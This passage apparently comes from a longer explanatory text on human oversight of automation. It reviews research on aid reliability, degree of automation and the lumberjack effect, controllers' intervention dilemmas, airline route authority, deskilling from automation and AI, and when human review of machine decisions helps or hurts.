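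If these rates held for every approach, such an aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to do as well as no aid. An aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would produce stalls in 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39 per cent of approaches. One that was right 99 per cent of the time would reduce stalls to about 19 per cent, and that figure would hardly change even if every wrong message caused a stall. A good aid can therefore prevent many accidents overall and still leave the pilot much worse off when it fails.

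Sarter and Schroeder's findings favour status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A command may still be better in an emergency such as a stall, when a pilot has no time to reason. Most route choices allow more time, which is a reason to show people the evidence before the answer. Pilots also overlooked the traffic at Hanover most often when the program recommended an airport. But a status display can mislead people too, as it did in the icing experiment.

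### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage of the work or took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 (the measure fell with every step up in automation) to +1 (it rose with every step). A value of 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

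| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| How heavy people felt their workload was | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine work and worse recovery from a breakdown. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Workload fell with more automation, but the fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two experiments people felt much busier. Tau uses only rankings, so it doesn't measure how large any of these effects were.

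The contrast was sharper in six experiments where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, the point where a machine begins to gain authority over the decision. Average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This is often given as the reason to keep people involved in choosing, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

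A "breakdown" in these experiments also meant that the automation stopped and people did the task by hand. A route planner that stops working is inconvenient, but the failure is easy to notice. The accidents and incidents in aircraft, cars and software mostly involved systems that kept working and followed or chose a bad route. The meta-analysis counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, and it used Sarter and Schroeder's experiment only in its figures for routine performance.

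*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants controlled simulated air traffic with a simple aid that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. Some participants also had a more advanced aid. Reliable highlighting helped them notice when the advanced aid failed, but more of them missed the problem when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had let it direct their attention. A second aid is therefore a useful check only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first.

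### Whether the pattern holds for experts

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis relies mostly on students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and only two of those had professionals doing tasks similar to their normal work. One was Sarter and Schroeder's. The other, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of more automation on any of its measures.

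They also doubt that designers can rank real systems from less to more automated. According to an FAA working group they cite, several airlines wrote policies that ranked automation in fixed levels, then gave them up. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system on and off independently, and the combinations don't fall into a single order.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer helped the crews through their operating procedures and did more of the work in some conditions than in others. The crews were more aware of the situation when the computer did more. The researchers found neither the expected drop in workload nor the expected decline in performance when something failed.

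In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that this was not a fair test. Three of the four were from the team behind the meta-analysis. They point out that a valve in the plant failed, while the computer guiding the crews kept working correctly. Automation that keeps working might well make people better at handling a broken valve. The awareness measure covered which readings were important, but not their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, and crews did report feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

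The objection about the valve is decisive because the prediction concerns failures of the automation. But the reply doesn't provide the missing evidence about experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open. Professionals may cope better than students because they know what a normal plant or flight looks like, or worse because they have seen the automation succeed thousands of times, while a student in an experiment has seen it succeed for an hour.

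### A silent aircraft and four controllers

In the laboratory experiments, researchers mostly told people when to take over, but under management by exception the supervisor has to decide that herself. Dekker and Woods examined that decision under the proposed "free flight" rules, which would let crews choose their own routes. No such system existed, so they invented incidents that might happen in one. They trained four controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot on the proposed rules, using mock pages from future handbooks, and showed them a drawing of a future radar screen.

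In one incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting failed too, so nobody knew how high it was. It might have continued to its home base or landed at the nearest suitable airport. The group considered four responses, each leaving more of the choice to the crews than the one before:

1. Take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. One participant said this would be "a mad scramble", and another that the spacing might be twice what they needed.
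2. Let the crews carry on, but have them announce every move beforehand. A busy controller would have too many messages to deal with.
3. Take control of only the aircraft at the front. Nobody knew what those behind would do, and the controllers might end up putting aircraft together.
4. Warn everyone about the silent aircraft. Without its altitude or intentions, there was little useful to tell them.

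One controller finally asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

The controllers had to decide when to step in, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take from each, and they did not agree on any of the three. These decisions constrained each other. Controllers who stepped in early had to restrict many aircraft, because nobody yet knew which ones would be affected. If they waited, they had time to instruct only a few, which would then be flying among others that were still choosing for themselves.

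Supervisors may also struggle to learn from experience. A controller who steps in early to prevent a conflict doesn't find out whether it would have happened without her. Over time she may decide she intervenes too much and start waiting longer, until a near miss scares her into acting early again.

The study can't show how often controllers would get stuck, because it tested only six people on an incident designed to be awkward. The participants had also only just learned the rules, though Dekker and Woods argue that practice wouldn't remove the dilemma. The result is more convincing because these professionals could talk for as long as they liked and still found no good moment to step in.

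Dekker and Woods wanted a system that continuously reports how hard it is working to keep things on target, instead of one that sounds an alarm when it has reached its limit. The supervisor could then look into a problem before she has to take over. A coding agent, for example, could report that it was on its third attempt at a repair. The programmer would learn more from that than from silence followed by a finished result.

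### When airlines began to choose their own routes

US airlines took over much of the authority to choose routes in the 1990s, and some of the researchers behind the flight-planning experiments studied the results. Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999), in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*, describe three arrangements:

- **By directive:** FAA traffic managers told airlines which route each flight could use.
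- **By permission, from 1992:** An airline could ask for a different route, and traffic managers approved or refused it.
- **By exception, from 1995:** Under the expanded National Route Program, airlines filed the routes they preferred, subject to some limits, and the FAA stepped in when weather or traffic made it necessary.

In this case, traffic managers handed authority to airlines. The airlines knew their own costs, but the traffic managers knew which airspace would be congested. The case shows what happens when authority moves without the relevant knowledge, whether or not a machine is involved.

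Asking permission worked well but took a lot of staff time. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year, had 75 per cent of them approved and estimated that it saved 13.4 million pounds of fuel, or nearly 1,200 pounds per approved request. Each side also learned from the conversations what the other cared about. Airline staff learned which routes were likely to be free and when, and their requests improved over time.

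After 1995 the airlines no longer had to ask, so much of that teaching stopped. One dispatcher compared filing routes under the new rules to "shooting ducks in the dark". Smith and colleagues checked such complaints against five months of one airline's records, which covered 21,334 flights on routes it had chosen. They grouped the flights by airports, departure time and aircraft type, and found 267 groups with at least 20 flights. In 94 of these, or 35 per cent, the aircraft routinely burned more fuel than the airline had predicted. Chance alone would have produced about 13 such groups at the usual significance threshold. In roughly 20 of the 94, the extra fuel exceeded the saving the airline had expected from choosing its own route.

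Flights from Los Angeles to Dallas had the most trouble. Airlines liked a route that passed north of the restricted airspace at White Sands, New Mexico. When too many aircraft took it, traffic managers sent some back to the standard southern route after take-off. Students who followed 189 of these flights in the summer of 1996 found that 39 were sent back, including 30 of the 83 due in Dallas for the midday rush. The airline had expected those 39 to burn 2 to 5 per cent less fuel than if they had filed the standard route, but on average they burned slightly more.

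A dispatcher could not have found the problem by examining her route more carefully, because the route was good until other flights filled it.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the change still saved a significant amount of fuel overall, and controllers continued to keep the aircraft apart. The airline's fuel predictions may also have been too low for reasons unrelated to the program. The figures therefore don't show that the FAA handed over the choice too soon. The airlines lacked a way to learn about congestion, and the researchers recommended giving them one instead of going back to requests. They proposed software that would show airlines where their flights were repeatedly delayed or rerouted, and let them discuss the pattern with traffic managers afterwards, when both had time.

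Some decisions later moved back to the FAA. Smith, Billings and colleagues, in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Work in the National Airspace System*, describe evenings when northbound departures from New York threatened to overload the airspace above. Traffic managers used to stop all these departures, often for about 45 minutes. Under a new procedure, airlines named in advance any flights that could not accept a low altitude, and fuelled the others for either a low or a higher one. Shortly before departure, traffic managers picked two to four short flights to stay at 22,000 feet. Each side made the part of the decision it knew most about, and a brief midday consultation replaced separate requests for each flight.

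### Skills that people lose or never learn

Bainbridge feared that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned before automation, and that the next generation wouldn't have them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

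This suggests that physical skills last longer than Bainbridge expected, but the weaker skills are the ones a pilot needs to judge a route. A crew like the one near Cali could control the aircraft well and still not know where it was. Sixteen pilots are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The researchers suggested that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep these skills better.

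Drivers may lose something similar. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those with more lifetime satnav use had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satnavs most since the first test. A self-perceived poor sense of direction did not explain the heavy use, which makes it somewhat more likely that satnavs caused the decline. However, 13 people is a very small sample, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to use satnavs.

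*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain some of the fall, because the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random.

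In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned half of 52 software engineers to use an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar programming library. The engineers with AI were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The study covered a single short task with a chat assistant, so the effect of months with a coding agent could be larger or smaller. The result is more worrying for beginners than for experts, because someone who has never learned how a program works can't recover that knowledge with a little practice.

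Losing a skill matters when a company names a person as the safeguard and still counts on them to have that skill. If nobody will need the skill again, the loss doesn't matter. Few passengers, for example, are worse off because airline pilots can't navigate by the stars.

### When the person adds the error

People also choose badly without a machine, so these findings may not be a reason to leave more decisions to them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing expert judgement with a formula or statistical rule, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The two did about equally well in many of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority.

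Adding a person to a good machine can also make the result worse. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a similar problem with modern AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI alone did better.

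Suppose a program chooses 100 routes and gets 5 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 3 of the 5 but also replaces 4 of the 95 good routes with worse ones leaves 6 bad routes, one more than if she had not intervened. If she stepped in only when she had information the program lacked, such as a bridge closure missing from its map, she might correct just 2 mistakes but spoil no good routes, leaving 3 bad ones.

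The experiments are limited evidence about route choice. Most ask people to classify or predict something using information that the machine also has, whereas dispatchers and drivers often have information that the machine lacks. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler reviewed studies published from 2018 to 2024 on people working with AI, and write that research often overlooks the dynamics of such work. Averages over many ordinary decisions are also weak evidence about rare decisions in which a mistake would be fatal.

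The case against routine human review is strong when the reviewer has little to add, as in Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers. The airlines' experience suggests that people's time is better spent telling the planner, before it chooses a route, which flights can't fly low, which roads have flooded or which customers pay tax differently. They can then review the finished route only when they know something the planner was not given.
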